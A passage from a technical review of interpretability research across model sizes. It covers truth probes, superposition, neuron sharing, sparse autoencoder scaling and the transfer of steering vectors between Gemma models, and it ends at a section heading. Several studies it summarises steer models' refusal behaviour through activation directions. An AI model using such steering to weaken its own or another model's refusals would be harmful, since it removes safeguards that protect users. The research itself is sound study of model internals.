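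In their toy data, each example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can tell from the first pair which case it is in. If there are many possible attributes, this saves it

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

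bits when it predicts the second attribute. The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true, 0.72 bits at 80% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Truth is therefore worth tracking even when falsehoods are rare, though the incentive is small.

Ravfogel and colleagues analysed how a one-layer transformer does this. It retrieves the correct attribute for the first subject and, in effect, subtracts the attribute given in the input. The two cancel if they match; otherwise both remain, and the activation vector is longer. The model then rescales every vector to a standard length, which turns the difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction.

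For example, suppose each vector has a constant coordinate of 1, a coordinate of 1 for the current token, and a mismatch part with length 0 for a true pair and 2 for a false one. The vectors then have length √2 for true pairs and √6 for false ones. Rescaling them to unit length changes the constant coordinate from 1 in both cases to 1/√2 = 0.71 for true pairs and 1/√6 = 0.41 for false ones, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.56 on that coordinate separates them perfectly.

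With 99% true examples, a one-layer model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but a probe could not read truth from it until about 7,500. Small transformers trained on English sentences went through the same two phases in the same order. Ravfogel and colleagues also varied the toy model's width and the number of facts, and truth became linearly readable in every combination except those with the narrowest model, which had a width of 32. In this setting, a model needs only a very small minimum size to develop a truth feature.

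Some of this carries over to real models. When false statements came before a factual sentence, Llama 3 8B gave the correct completion less than a quarter of the probability it gave after true ones. Adding the truth direction at layer 11 tended to raise that probability again. In Pythia 6.9B, recall and a truth signal grew together during training:

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUC of truth probe |
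|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

An untrained model has learned nothing about facts and should score an AUC of about 0.5, so the 0.38 measured before training suggests noise of about 0.12. The rise over the whole run is much larger than that, but the change after step 20,000 is not. There is no clear gap between memorising and separating true from false. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that rescaling creates the signal in this model, where it builds up gradually over many layers. The toy mechanism is therefore one way a truth direction can form, but probably not the main one in Pythia.

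Factual recall may contribute to the trend in Llama 2. If a model can represent a statement as false only when it has learned the relevant fact, the truth direction will look clearer in models that have learned more facts, as larger models usually have. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by choosing statements their models were very likely to interpret correctly. A stricter comparison would keep only statements that models of every size complete correctly. The fact-recall probes on Pythia used separate labels for each model, and their AUC was flat from 1.4B to 12B.

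### A map of the world at every size

No such minimum has been found for the location of cities in the models tested so far. Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of a city named in the prompt, and recovered a map of the world from the residual stream of all 17 models. They chose the layer separately for each model and scored the probes on cities held out from training.

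The contrast with truth in Llama 2 makes sense. A model can store each city's location with its name, and large cities appear often in text. But a general truth direction has to apply to cities, translations and numbers alike, so a model probably needs more capacity or training to develop one, even if it already knows the individual facts.

The map might still require a minimum model size below the range of the audit. The smallest model audited, Qwen3 0.6B, was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as much text as any Pythia model. Running the same probe on Pythia 70M and 160M would show whether the map depends on size, on training or on neither. Leaving out all the cities of some countries when training the probe would also help. A probe that has only learned where each country is can place Lyon quite well after training on Paris and Marseille, but it would fail on a country missing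 from its training data.

Only intervening on the coordinates could show whether a model uses this map to answer questions about distance or direction, and whether larger models use it more.

### Superposition and width

The general theory behind many of these trends is superposition, in which a model represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, and each feature slightly disturbs the readings of others. Features can overlap less in a wider model because its layers have more dimensions.

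The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is a sum of d terms, each with mean zero and variance 1/d². The sum has variance 1/d, so the typical overlap between random directions is 1/√d, which is 0.022 at a width of 2,048 and 0.011 at 8,192. Large overlaps become rare much faster than the typical overlap shrinks. Roughly one random pair in 170,000 overlaps by more than 0.1 at a width of 2,048, and practically none do at 8,192.

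Small overlaps matter because many features are active at once. If m other features are active with a strength of 1, their disturbances partly cancel, and the typical error in a reading is √(m/d), where d is the model's width. With 50 active features, this error is 0.31 in Pythia 70M (d = 512) and 0.11 in Pythia 6.9B (d = 4,096). The squared error is proportional to 1/d, so doubling the width halves the loss from interference if that loss is proportional to the squared error.

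That prediction holds only if the number of active features stays the same. A model with eight times the width that also activates eight times as many features has the same error. Since larger models learn more features, we can't tell from the theory alone whether any one feature should get easier to read. Training can also find better directions than random ones, by placing features at right angles if they often occur together and letting others overlap.

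Width also increases too little to explain the results on truth. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096 and the 13B model 5,120, so the typical random overlap falls only from 0.0156 to 0.0140. Between the same two models, the plots of number comparisons changed from grouping statements by similar wording to clearly separating true statements from false ones. Something other than overlap must explain most of this change, such as extra layers or better knowledge of the facts.

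### What the neuron data support

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* draws a further prediction from work on toy models, which represent their most common and important features with dedicated neurons and store the many rarer ones in superposition. The harm from sharing neurons depends on how often the features occur together. Two independent features that each occur in 1% of tokens occur together in only 0.01%, so they rarely cause the kind of interference that is hardest to correct. Features for particular word pairs are ideal for sharing because a token can end only one such pair, so no two of these features occur together.

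The Pythia neurons fit this well. A neuron in the 70M model responds to "prime factors" and to a long list of unrelated phrases. Three neurons in one layer each respond to "social security" and to much else, but the sum of their activations separates that phrase almost perfectly from others containing one of its words. For example, if each neuron gives 1 for "social security" and 1 for its own unrelated phrases, "social security" gets a total of 3 and each unrelated phrase gets 1. Language and programming language, which apply to whole documents, more often have neurons that seem to respond to nothing else. One neuron in Pythia 1B is active on the word "return" only in Go code.

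The theory also predicts that features move from shared to dedicated neurons as models grow. Features for programming languages and facts about people fit this prediction, but those for compound words do not, since they need about as many neurons in the 6.9B model as in the small ones. This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, which would still have to share neurons in a model with half a million of them. In all seven models, the early layers had large input weights and strongly negative offsets, which is the pattern the researchers expect from heavy sharing.

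Superposition alone does not predict that simple text features will need more neurons in larger models, so the researchers add splitting to their explanation. But with both processes, the theory can explain a rise, a fall or no change in the neuron count after the fact. A stronger test would be to predict the direction for each feature in advance, from how common it is and how naturally it divides into narrower ones.

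Comparing two Pythia models can help separate the effect of width from other effects of size. The 1B and 1.4B models both have a width of 2,048 and the same number of neurons in each layer, but the larger one has 24 layers instead of 16. If layer size determines how a model shares its neurons among features, sparse probes should need about the same number of neurons in both. A clear difference would suggest that the cause is depth, or how well each model has learned the feature.

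## Sparse autoencoders on larger models

Researchers can compare models using the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons, but they then have to track the number of latents in the SAE's dictionary as well as the size of the model. If a concept has more latents in a larger model, the cause could be the size of the model or the size of the dictionary.

### How the error falls as the dictionary grows

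Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-4 that have exactly k active latents on each token. Many earlier SAEs were trained with a penalty on the total activity of the latents, which shrinks every activation towards zero and controls the number of active latents only indirectly. Setting k lets researchers vary the dictionary while holding sparsity constant.

Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with different numbers of latents, n, and different values of k until the error stopped falling. They then fitted one formula to the results (ln is the natural logarithm):

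L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

L is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the average. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second doesn't contain n, so for a given k, L can't fall below it however large the dictionary is.

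Collecting the terms with ln n gives n an exponent of −0.017 − 0.042 ln k, which is −0.163 at k = 32. Doubling the number of latents then multiplies the first term by 2^(−0.163) = 0.893, a cut of about 11%. At k = 128 the exponent is −0.221 and the cut is about 14%. Halving the first term takes about 71 times as many latents at k = 32 and about 23 times as many at k = 128.

The formula gives these errors for two dictionary sizes:

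| k | Latents | Part that depends on n | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 million | 0.157 | 0.199 | 0.356 |
| 32 | 16 million | 0.100 | 0.199 | 0.299 |
| 128 | 1 million | 0.100 | 0.177 | 0.277 |
| 128 | 16 million | 0.054 | 0.177 | 0.231 |

Raising k, the number of active latents per token, from 32 to 128 lowers the error more than making the dictionary 16 times as large. Two SAEs with dictionaries of the same size can therefore differ a lot in quality if one has a higher k.

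The formula describes one model, and it holds only while k is small compared with the width of the residual stream. The cause of the floor is also unclear. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sparse list of directions can't capture.

### Larger models need larger dictionaries

To test the effect of model size, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 32 on a series of models that differed in size but shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup. This comparison is better controlled than most public model families allow, but outside researchers can't repeat it because the models are private. Larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. They also had a worse exponent, so adding latents reduced the error more slowly.

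A small difference in the exponent greatly changes how many more latents are needed to reduce the error. If the exponent is −0.20 in a small model and −0.16 in a large one, halving the part of the error that depends on dictionary size takes 32 times as many latents in the small model and 76 times as many in the large one.

A larger model might need more latents because it has more features in total, or because more features are active on each token. In the second case, the limit would be k rather than the size of the dictionary. If a token has 60 active features, an SAE with k = 32 can reconstruct it well only if some latents represent combinations of features, and covering the many possible combinations would take many latents. The experiment can't separate the two explanations because k was the same for every model.

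If latents stand for combinations, a concept such as "legal language" may be spread across separate latents for contracts, court rulings and privacy policies, even though the model represents legal language along a single direction.

Even a very large SAE leaves out much of what a large model uses. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstructions from a 16-million-latent SAE, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Scores on that measure run high because zeroing the residual stream does enormous damage.

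### Which concepts get a latent

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton and colleagues, 2024) applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. The more often a concept occurred in text, the more likely it was to have a latent. This is because SAEs are trained to reduce total error, and a latent for a concept that appears once every thousand tokens reduces that error far more than a latent for an equally strong concept that appears once every million.

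As a simplified example, suppose concepts follow Zipf's law, so that the 100th most common concept is 100 times as rare as the most common one, and an SAE gives one latent to each concept, starting with the most common. An SAE with a million latents would then cover concepts up to about 60 times as rare as the rarest one covered by an SAE with 16,000 latents.

If a larger model represents more concepts, and some of the additional ones are fairly common, they push others down the frequency ranking. A concept ranked 15,000th in the small model may rank 20,000th in the large one and so lose its latent in the smaller dictionary, even if the large model represents it just as clearly. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a feature. A linear probe would be a better test because it doesn't depend on the concept's rank.

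A dictionary's stated size can also overstate how many of its latents are in use. One of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, but only 12 million were alive, meaning that they had been active at least once in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues reduced the number of dead latents by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder and adding a training term that uses dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Only 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent SAE were dead, which left about 15 million live latents, more than in the 34-million-latent dictionary.

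### Five model sizes with matching dictionaries

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) is the most useful public resource for separating the effects of model size from those of dictionary size. It includes SAEs trained on every layer of Gemma 3 at 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 260,000 latents. At four depths (25, 50, 65 and 85% of the way through each model), the residual stream also has dictionaries of about 65,000 and a million latents, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents per token.

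Researchers can therefore vary either the model or the dictionary while holding the other constant. Matching layers by relative depth removes another problem that complicated earlier comparisons.

However, dictionaries of the same size don't cover the five models equally well. The residual stream has 640 dimensions in the 270M model and 5,376 in the 27B model, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 26 latents per dimension in the smallest model and 3 in the largest. Based on Gao and colleagues' findings, a dictionary of this size should also leave a larger reconstruction error in the 27B model.

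McDougall and colleagues compared how often latents are active across model sizes and depths, using 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Most latents were rarely active at any size. Training partly caused this similarity, because it penalised frequently active latents so heavily that none were active on more than 10% of tokens. The similarity is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves are alike.

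Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, used these SAEs to test whether words for things that people put in the same category, such as different birds, activate similar sets of latents. They measured the similarity of two words as the number of latents active on both, divided by the number active on either. They then grouped the words by similarity and scored how well the groups matched human categories, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The table gives the score at each model's best layer, along with the score from raw activations for comparison.

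| Gemma 3 model | Raw activations | 16k latents, 60–150 active | 16k latents, 30–60 active | 262k latents, 60–150 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 0.471 | 0.421 | 0.379 | 0.463 |
| 1B | 0.488 | 0.456 | 0.411 | 0.470 |
| 4B | 0.438 | 0.466 | 0.412 | 0.432 |
| 12B | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.397 | 0.409 |
| 27B | 0.397 | 0.439 | 0.275 | 0.444 |

The SAE columns show no steady trend. The SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents show a sharp drop at 27B, but neither of the less sparse dictionaries does. The layers may explain the difference, since the SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents exist at only a few depths in each model and the others exist at every layer. The raw activations match human categories slightly less well in the larger models, though nothing suggests that a more capable model should group words as people do.

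### Latents that switch off when the context changes

To count the latents for a concept, a researcher has to assume that roughly the same latents are active whenever the concept is present. Bolik and colleagues tested this assumption by putting adjectives in front of 200 nouns, up to five per noun, in a fixed sentence such as "This is a yellow shovel." If latents worked like a list of properties, "yellow" would add some latents to the word "shovel" and leave the existing ones active.

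Adding adjectives to a noun switched off many of the noun's latents. In the 270M Gemma 3 model, typically between 20% and 60% of them switched off, depending on the layer and the number of adjectives. In deeper layers, a single adjective switched off about half, and further adjectives had less effect. The trends were broadly similar in the other four Gemma 3 models, so this instability persists from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

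The number of latents found for a concept depends on which phrases are tested. Suppose "shovel", "yellow shovel" and "rusty shovel" each activate 50 latents on the noun, and each longer phrase shares 25 with the bare noun. A researcher who tests only the bare noun finds 50 latents for the concept, while one who tests all three phrases may find up to 100. If the larger model in a comparison is tested on more varied text, its concepts will appear to have more latents.

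Some of the instability could come from the sparsity constraint. In a TopK SAE, a new latent can become active only if another one drops out. The SAEs for Gemma 3 have a separate threshold for each latent, so they do not have this limit, but they lost latents too.

Another possible cause is interference between overlapping directions. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added a random mixture of up to 2,000 latent directions, scaled to the residual norm, to the activation for a noun and checked which of the noun's latents were still active. In the Gemma 3 models, mixtures with positive weights switched off many latents, but mainly in the early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives tended to grow with depth. Interference may contribute, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern. Steering also adds directions to activations, but Bolik and colleagues did not examine the text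 the models produced, so the results don't show whether larger models are easier to steer.

Many of the latents had not vanished completely. In the 270M model, up to about 60% of those lost in the middle layers had been active in earlier layers, usually on the noun itself. Around 80% of these had a score close to zero at the layer where they dropped out, and few had a strongly negative one. Counting each latent as either on or off exaggerates these changes. Comparing activation strengths before the threshold is applied would give a steadier measure.

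### Do latents last longer in larger models?

Concepts also differ in how much text they span. The topic of a paragraph lasts for many tokens, while the word "function" in a piece of code lasts for one. Ordinary SAEs treat every token separately, so they don't represent how long a concept lasts.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each latent a memory. If a_t is the latent's activation on token t, the decoder reconstructs the residual stream from a running value h_t:

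h_t = λ · h_(t−1) + (1 − λ) · a_t

Each latent learns its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the latent depends only on the current token, and at λ = 0.9 it keeps 90% of its value from one token to the next. Training raises λ when carrying a latent forward helps reconstruct later tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, latents with high λ tended to follow subjects such as cosmology, while those with low λ responded to particular strings such as "all of".

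Luo and colleagues trained these SAEs on ten models: seven Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B. The median λ tended to rise with model size, with a rank correlation of 0.927 over all ten models and 0.893 within Pythia. In Pythia, the median rose from 0.125 at 160M to 0.338 at 12B. This rise is much larger than the variation from changing either of two settings in the 160M model, where the median ranged from 0.134 to 0.142 across starting values of λ and from 0.122 to 0.151 across training sequence lengths.

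A latent's value typically fades within a few tokens at every model size, though more slowly in the largest Pythia model than in the smallest. With the median λ, 12.5% of the value remains after one token in the smallest model and 34% in the largest. After three tokens, 0.2% and 4% remain. Even at the 95th percentile of λ, which is 0.445 in the smallest model and 0.622 in the largest, only 2% and 9% remain after five tokens. λ doesn't measure whether a latent becomes active again on later tokens.

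The dictionaries had 16,384 latents for every model, and about 20 new latents could become active on each token. Using the same limit for every model could by itself make λ rise with model size. The memory lets the decoder use latents left over from earlier tokens, so it reads several hundred non-zero values per token instead of 20. If larger models have more active features per token, a higher λ would help their SAEs more by getting around the limit of 20.

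The available figures are consistent with this. When Luo and colleagues let the decoder use all the values instead of the 20 largest, the share of variance it explained rose from 0.921 to 0.933 in Pythia 160M, and from 0.689 to 0.725 in Gemma 2 2B. The larger model, whose activations were harder to reconstruct, gained three times as much. The comparison is only suggestive because it covers just two models, from different families.

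Luo and colleagues call their comparison of model sizes an initial analysis and suggest that larger models may have more capacity to track long contexts. Training the SAEs for the larger Pythia models with more latents and a higher limit would show whether λ still rises with model size. They also measured how strongly the residual stream stays aligned with a latent's direction after the latent is active, but only in Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. They could still detect this alignment 512 tokens later in natural documents. Repeating this measurement with ordinary SAEs across the Pythia models would show how persistence in the language model itself changes with size, without the learned memory.

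### Steering with single latents

A comparison of steering with SAE latents shows that the choice of layer can easily reverse a trend. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues steered the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B with one latent at a time. They picked latents that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, and increased the strength from 0.25 to at most 20, stopping once the refusal rate on 100 prompts had risen by 10 percentage points. They counted a latent as unresponsive if it never produced this rise. All the dictionaries in the table have about 16,000 latents.

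| | 2B, layer 20 | 2B, layer 22 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative depth | 77% | 85% | 48% | 86% |
| Unresponsive latents | 12% | 27% | 3% | 46% |
| Average strength needed by the others | 3.39 | 3.84 | 4.25 | 4.83 |
| Correlation between crowding and strength needed | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.55 | −0.33 |

When both models are steered at layer 20, the 9B model has fewer unresponsive latents, and Khan and colleagues describe it as dramatically more steerable. When the layers are matched by relative depth, it has more unresponsive latents. The second comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show that latents lose influence with scale, because the 9B model may have been steered more weakly. Khan and colleagues used the same steering strengths in both models and didn't scale them to the residual norm.

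The last row covers crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Latents in crowded regions tended to need less steering strength. A likely reason is that adding one direction also raises the readings along similar directions, some of which promote the same behaviour. This relationship is stronger in the 9B model when layers are matched by number and weaker when they are matched by relative depth, so the comparison between models reverses in the same way.

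Dictionary size made almost no difference in the one case where the researchers changed it alone. With about 65,000 latents at layer 20 of the 2B model, 11% were unresponsive and the average strength was again 3.39. All these figures are rough because the refusal detector looked for keywords and caught only 57.5% of actual refusals.

### Different runs find different latents

Training an SAE twice on the same model can produce different latents. Paulo and Belrose compared SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points, and in a dictionary for Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared. If the number of latents for a concept changes between two runs on one model, a difference in that number between two models could also come from the random starting points.

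In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) measured how this depends on the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B, using 5 million to 500 million tokens. To compare two dictionaries, they matched their latents one-to-one to maximize total similarity, then counted the strongly similar pairs.

In one type of SAE for Gemma 2 2B, 2% of the latents trained on 5 million tokens had a strict match in the dictionary trained on 500 million, compared with 29% of those trained on 50 million. Yet the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million. A low reconstruction error therefore shows that the latents together describe the activations well, but another run may not find the same ones.

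Larger dictionaries need more training text. Gao and colleagues found that, for autoencoders trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for the error to settle grew as about n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Going from 16,000 latents to a million would therefore take about 15 times as much text. If a researcher enlarges the dictionary for a bigger model but keeps the same amount of training text, the bigger model's latents may be less reproducible than the smaller model's.

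Ghosh and colleagues review two replies to the objection. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by different sets of latents remain similar, even between language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in low-dimensional subspaces that reappear from run to run.

Both sides can be right. Suppose a model represents a group of related concepts in a plane. One run describes the plane with latents along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with latents along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The highest cosine similarity between latents from different runs is 0.71, so none has a close match, yet both runs have found the same plane. The replies support using SAEs to identify a subspace, but they don't justify relying on the number of latents within it, because a third run could cover the same plane with five.

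### Splitting, absorption and curved features

Feature splitting is the most direct threat to the reliability of feature counts, and McDougall and colleagues list understanding it as an open problem. A researcher may reasonably decide that the larger model needs a larger dictionary, but that dictionary may split a concept into more latents, which the researcher may mistake for a difference between the models.

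Keeping the dictionary the same size avoids this mistake but can hide real spreading, because the larger model's additional features must share the same number of latents and each concept may get fewer of them. Matching the SAEs by reconstruction error is fairer in principle, but it requires a larger dictionary for the larger model, and the extra latents may split old features as well as represent new ones. Reporting the count at several dictionary sizes for each model would show how much the result depends on dictionary size.

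A related problem is absorption, in which a specific latent encodes part of what a general latent would otherwise encode. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for animals and one for dogs. The dog latent can include the animal direction, so the animal latent can stay inactive on the word "dog" and the SAE uses one fewer active latent. A search for latents that respond to animals would then find one that misses dogs. The SAEs for Gemma 3 use Matryoshka training, which is meant to reduce absorption by requiring the earliest latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the later ones. In the adjective test, these SAEs still lost latents at rates similar to the others, so Bolik and colleagues think absorption is not the main cause of the instability.

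Studies cited by Bolik and colleagues found that language models arrange some features in circles or helices rather than along single directions. A model could represent the day of the week, for instance, as a position on a circle. Each SAE latent has only one direction, so an SAE has to use several latents to cover the circle.

The number of latents an SAE needs for a circular feature depends on k, the number of latents that can be active at once. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1 and only one active latent is available for it. The average squared error is 0.182 with four evenly spaced latents, 0.050 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen, and it keeps falling as more are added. If two active latents are available, four latents with directions at right angles reconstruct every point exactly, so adding more would not reduce the error.

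Michaud and colleagues (2025) studied how such curved features, or manifolds, affect SAE scaling. When n latents cover a D-dimensional surface piece by piece, the error falls roughly as n^(−2/D). A surface with many dimensions can therefore use very many latents while the error declines slowly. The slow decline in GPT-4 could come from many rare concepts, from surfaces of this kind or from both. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to tell which, so a larger model's need for more latents doesn't prove that it has proportionally more concepts.

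### Can a count of latents show that a concept has spread?

A count of latents can't show this spreading by itself, because several latents may point in nearly the same direction. Suppose a concept has ten latents in a large model, and every pair of their directions has a cosine similarity of 0.9. About 91% of the total squared length of the ten directions then lies along one common direction. The participation ratio, used earlier to measure the geometry of refusal, gives an effective number of 1.2 dimensions, compared with 10 if the latents were all at right angles to one another.

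This calculation is easy to add to any count, and it removes the simplest kind of false result. However, it describes only the dictionary, which may contain directions that reconstruct the activations well but don't affect the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore also need to ablate the directions in the model until the behaviour falls to a fixed level. If this takes more directions in the larger model than in the smaller one, and the difference holds across several dictionary sizes and random seeds, the concept has probably spread across more directions.

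*Gemma Scope 2* makes much of this possible for models up to 27 billion parameters. It has matching dictionaries for every model size at the four chosen depths, and repeated runs with different random seeds for one combination of dictionary size and sparsity. A researcher could begin with a concept that all five models handle well, such as whether a text is in French. Otherwise, a difference in the number of directions might only reflect the smallest model's failure to understand the concept.

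## Carrying a direction from a small model to a large one

Researchers can take a direction from the small model, translate it into the large model's activation space and use it there. This tests whether the two models share a feature more directly than counting latents does. If the large model shares the feature, the translated direction should work about as well as one found in the large model. Translating directions would also save money, because finding directions and training SAEs cost much less in a small model.

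### Translating between two residual streams

A direction from Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 coordinates, so a researcher can't simply add it to the 9B model's residual stream, which has 3,584. The usual solution is to run both models on the same ordinary text and record pairs of activations, h_S from the small model and h_L from the large one. The researcher then fits an affine map, which consists of a matrix M and an offset b:

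h_L ≈ M·h_S + b

Fitting minimizes the squared error, often with a penalty on large entries of M to reduce the influence of noise. The text has no labels for the concept of interest, so M will map the concept's direction correctly only if the general relation between the two models' activations also holds for that concept.

Adding a steering vector v to the small model's activation h_S changes the mapped activation from M·h_S + b to M·h_S + M·v + b. The offset b cancels in the difference, so the translated vector is M·v. The researcher then rescales this vector to a newly chosen strength, usually set as a fraction of the large model's residual norm.

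A probe needs a different rule because it takes an activation and returns a score. With weights w, it computes w·h_S. To use it on the large model, the researcher fits a second map in the reverse direction, h_S ≈ N·h_L + c, which estimates the small model's activation from the large model's. The score is then w·(N·h_L + c), which equals (Nᵀ·w)·h_L plus a constant, where Nᵀ is the transpose of N (its rows and columns swapped). The translated probe is therefore Nᵀ·w, not M·w.

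Suppose the small model's activation is (x, y), where x is how French a text is and y is how formal it is, and the large model stores the same information as (x + y, y). The activation (3, 2) in the small model then corresponds to (5, 2) in the large one. Steering towards French in the small model means adding (1, 0), which M maps to (1, 0). Adding this to (5, 2) gives (6, 2), which represents x = 4 and y = 2, as intended.

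Used as a probe, though, (1, 0) would give a score of 5 in the large model, because the first coordinate mixes French with formality. The reverse map recovers x by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so the transpose rule gives the probe (1, −1) and the correct score, 5 − 2 = 3. This vector would be a poor choice for steering, because adding it gives (6, 1), which raises x by 2 and lowers y by 1. The two rules give the same direction only when the map is a rotation, possibly combined with a change of scale.

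### From Gemma 2 2B to 9B

In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed that affine maps like these exist between models that share a tokenizer and training data. They fitted maps between Gemma 2 2B and 9B on 10 million tokens and compared mapped steering vectors with vectors computed directly in the steered model.

The refusal test used CAA vectors made from 128 harmless and 128 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1 judged whether the steered replies were harmless. Vectors from the 2B model had about the same effect on the 9B model as its own vectors, and vice versa. However, each average came from only 15 replies, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

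They also tested 13 multiple-choice behaviours, such as narcissism and preferring immediate reward. For each question, they measured the gap between the logits of the two answers after steering the 9B model with a native vector and with a mapped one. The two sets of gaps had average correlations of 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the behaviour.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the gaps differ between questions even without steering. If the native vector raised every gap by 2 and the mapped vector left them all unchanged, the correlation would still be 1. The mean squared differences were also small, at most 0.096, but that is good evidence only if native steering moved the gaps by much more. Steering with a random vector sent through the same map would show how much of the agreement comes from the questions.

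Two choices may have made the mapped vectors worse than necessary. Bello and colleagues added the offset b to every mapped vector, although it should cancel. This pushes the 9B model in the same direction for every behaviour. They also used layer 20 in both models, which is at a different relative depth in each.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used layers at more similar depths, layer 20 in the 2B model and layer 33 in the 9B. They steered the models to reply in another language, which is easy to check. To get a steering direction for each of 20 languages, they subtracted the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. The table shows how often the models replied in the target language to 163 prompts that didn't ask for it.

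| Language | 2B, native vector | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 69% | 7% | 56% |

The German vector transfers almost perfectly and the Greek vector hardly at all, yet native Greek vectors work very well in both models. The Greek direction exists in both, so the map must have failed to carry it. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that are more common in web text, which they used to fit the map. That text contained few Greek sentences, so mapping the Greek direction correctly would have improved the fit only slightly. A failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that a large model lacks a feature, unless the text used to fit the map contains enough examples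 of it.

The French and Italian results show the opposite problem. A model can be easier to steer than its native vectors suggest, and borrowed vectors can reveal this. Averaged over all 20 languages, native vectors succeeded 54% of the time in the 2B model and 32% in the 9B, so the larger model appears harder to steer. But the 2B model's French vector made the 9B reply in French 69% of the time, so the 9B's own French vector must have been poor. The same happened with Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, and it is unclear why.

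Vectors for formatting instructions transferred less well in the chat versions. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed those vectors at the end of the prompt, after special markers for conversation turns, and these markers don't occur in the web text used to fit the map.

### What the maps lose

Chen and colleagues' method is called model stitching because the map can join the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The joined model's prediction loss shows how much useful information the map preserves. Lower loss is better, and the original 2B and 9B models had losses of 2.52 and 2.36, respectively.

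| Path of the activations | Loss |
|---|---|
| 2B into 9B | 3.28 |
| 9B into 2B | 2.73 |
| 2B to 9B and back to 2B | 2.53 |
| 9B to 2B and back to 9B | 2.66 |

Mapping the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back leaves them almost unchanged, but mapping the 9B model's activations into the 2B model's space and back degrades them enough to raise the loss above that of an unmodified 2B model. Part of this degradation is unavoidable because the 9B model's activations have 3,584 dimensions and the 2B model's space has only 2,304. But the result still shows that the 9B model uses information that this map can't recover from the 2B model's space. Successful transfer of some directions is therefore not evidence that the smaller model has all of the larger model's features.

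Chen and colleagues also moved whole SAEs between models. The SAE from the 2B model left 21% of the variance unexplained in its own model and 42% after the move to the 9B model. A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for further training. In a test with Pythia 70M and 160M, starting from one cut the computation needed to reach a given high level of quality by 30 to 50%.

Some kinds of latent transferred better than others. To sort them, the researchers had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure. A sentence about buying apples, bananas and pears might become one about fostering cats, dogs and fish. The researchers classed latents that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. A latent for the last comma in a list would be structural, and one for food would be semantic.

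Between the small and medium versions of GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use most of their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The results fit this explanation, but poor coverage of rare topics in the text used for the mapping would produce the same pattern, as it probably did for Greek.

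### Shorter reasoning in Qwen3, from 1.7 to 235 billion parameters

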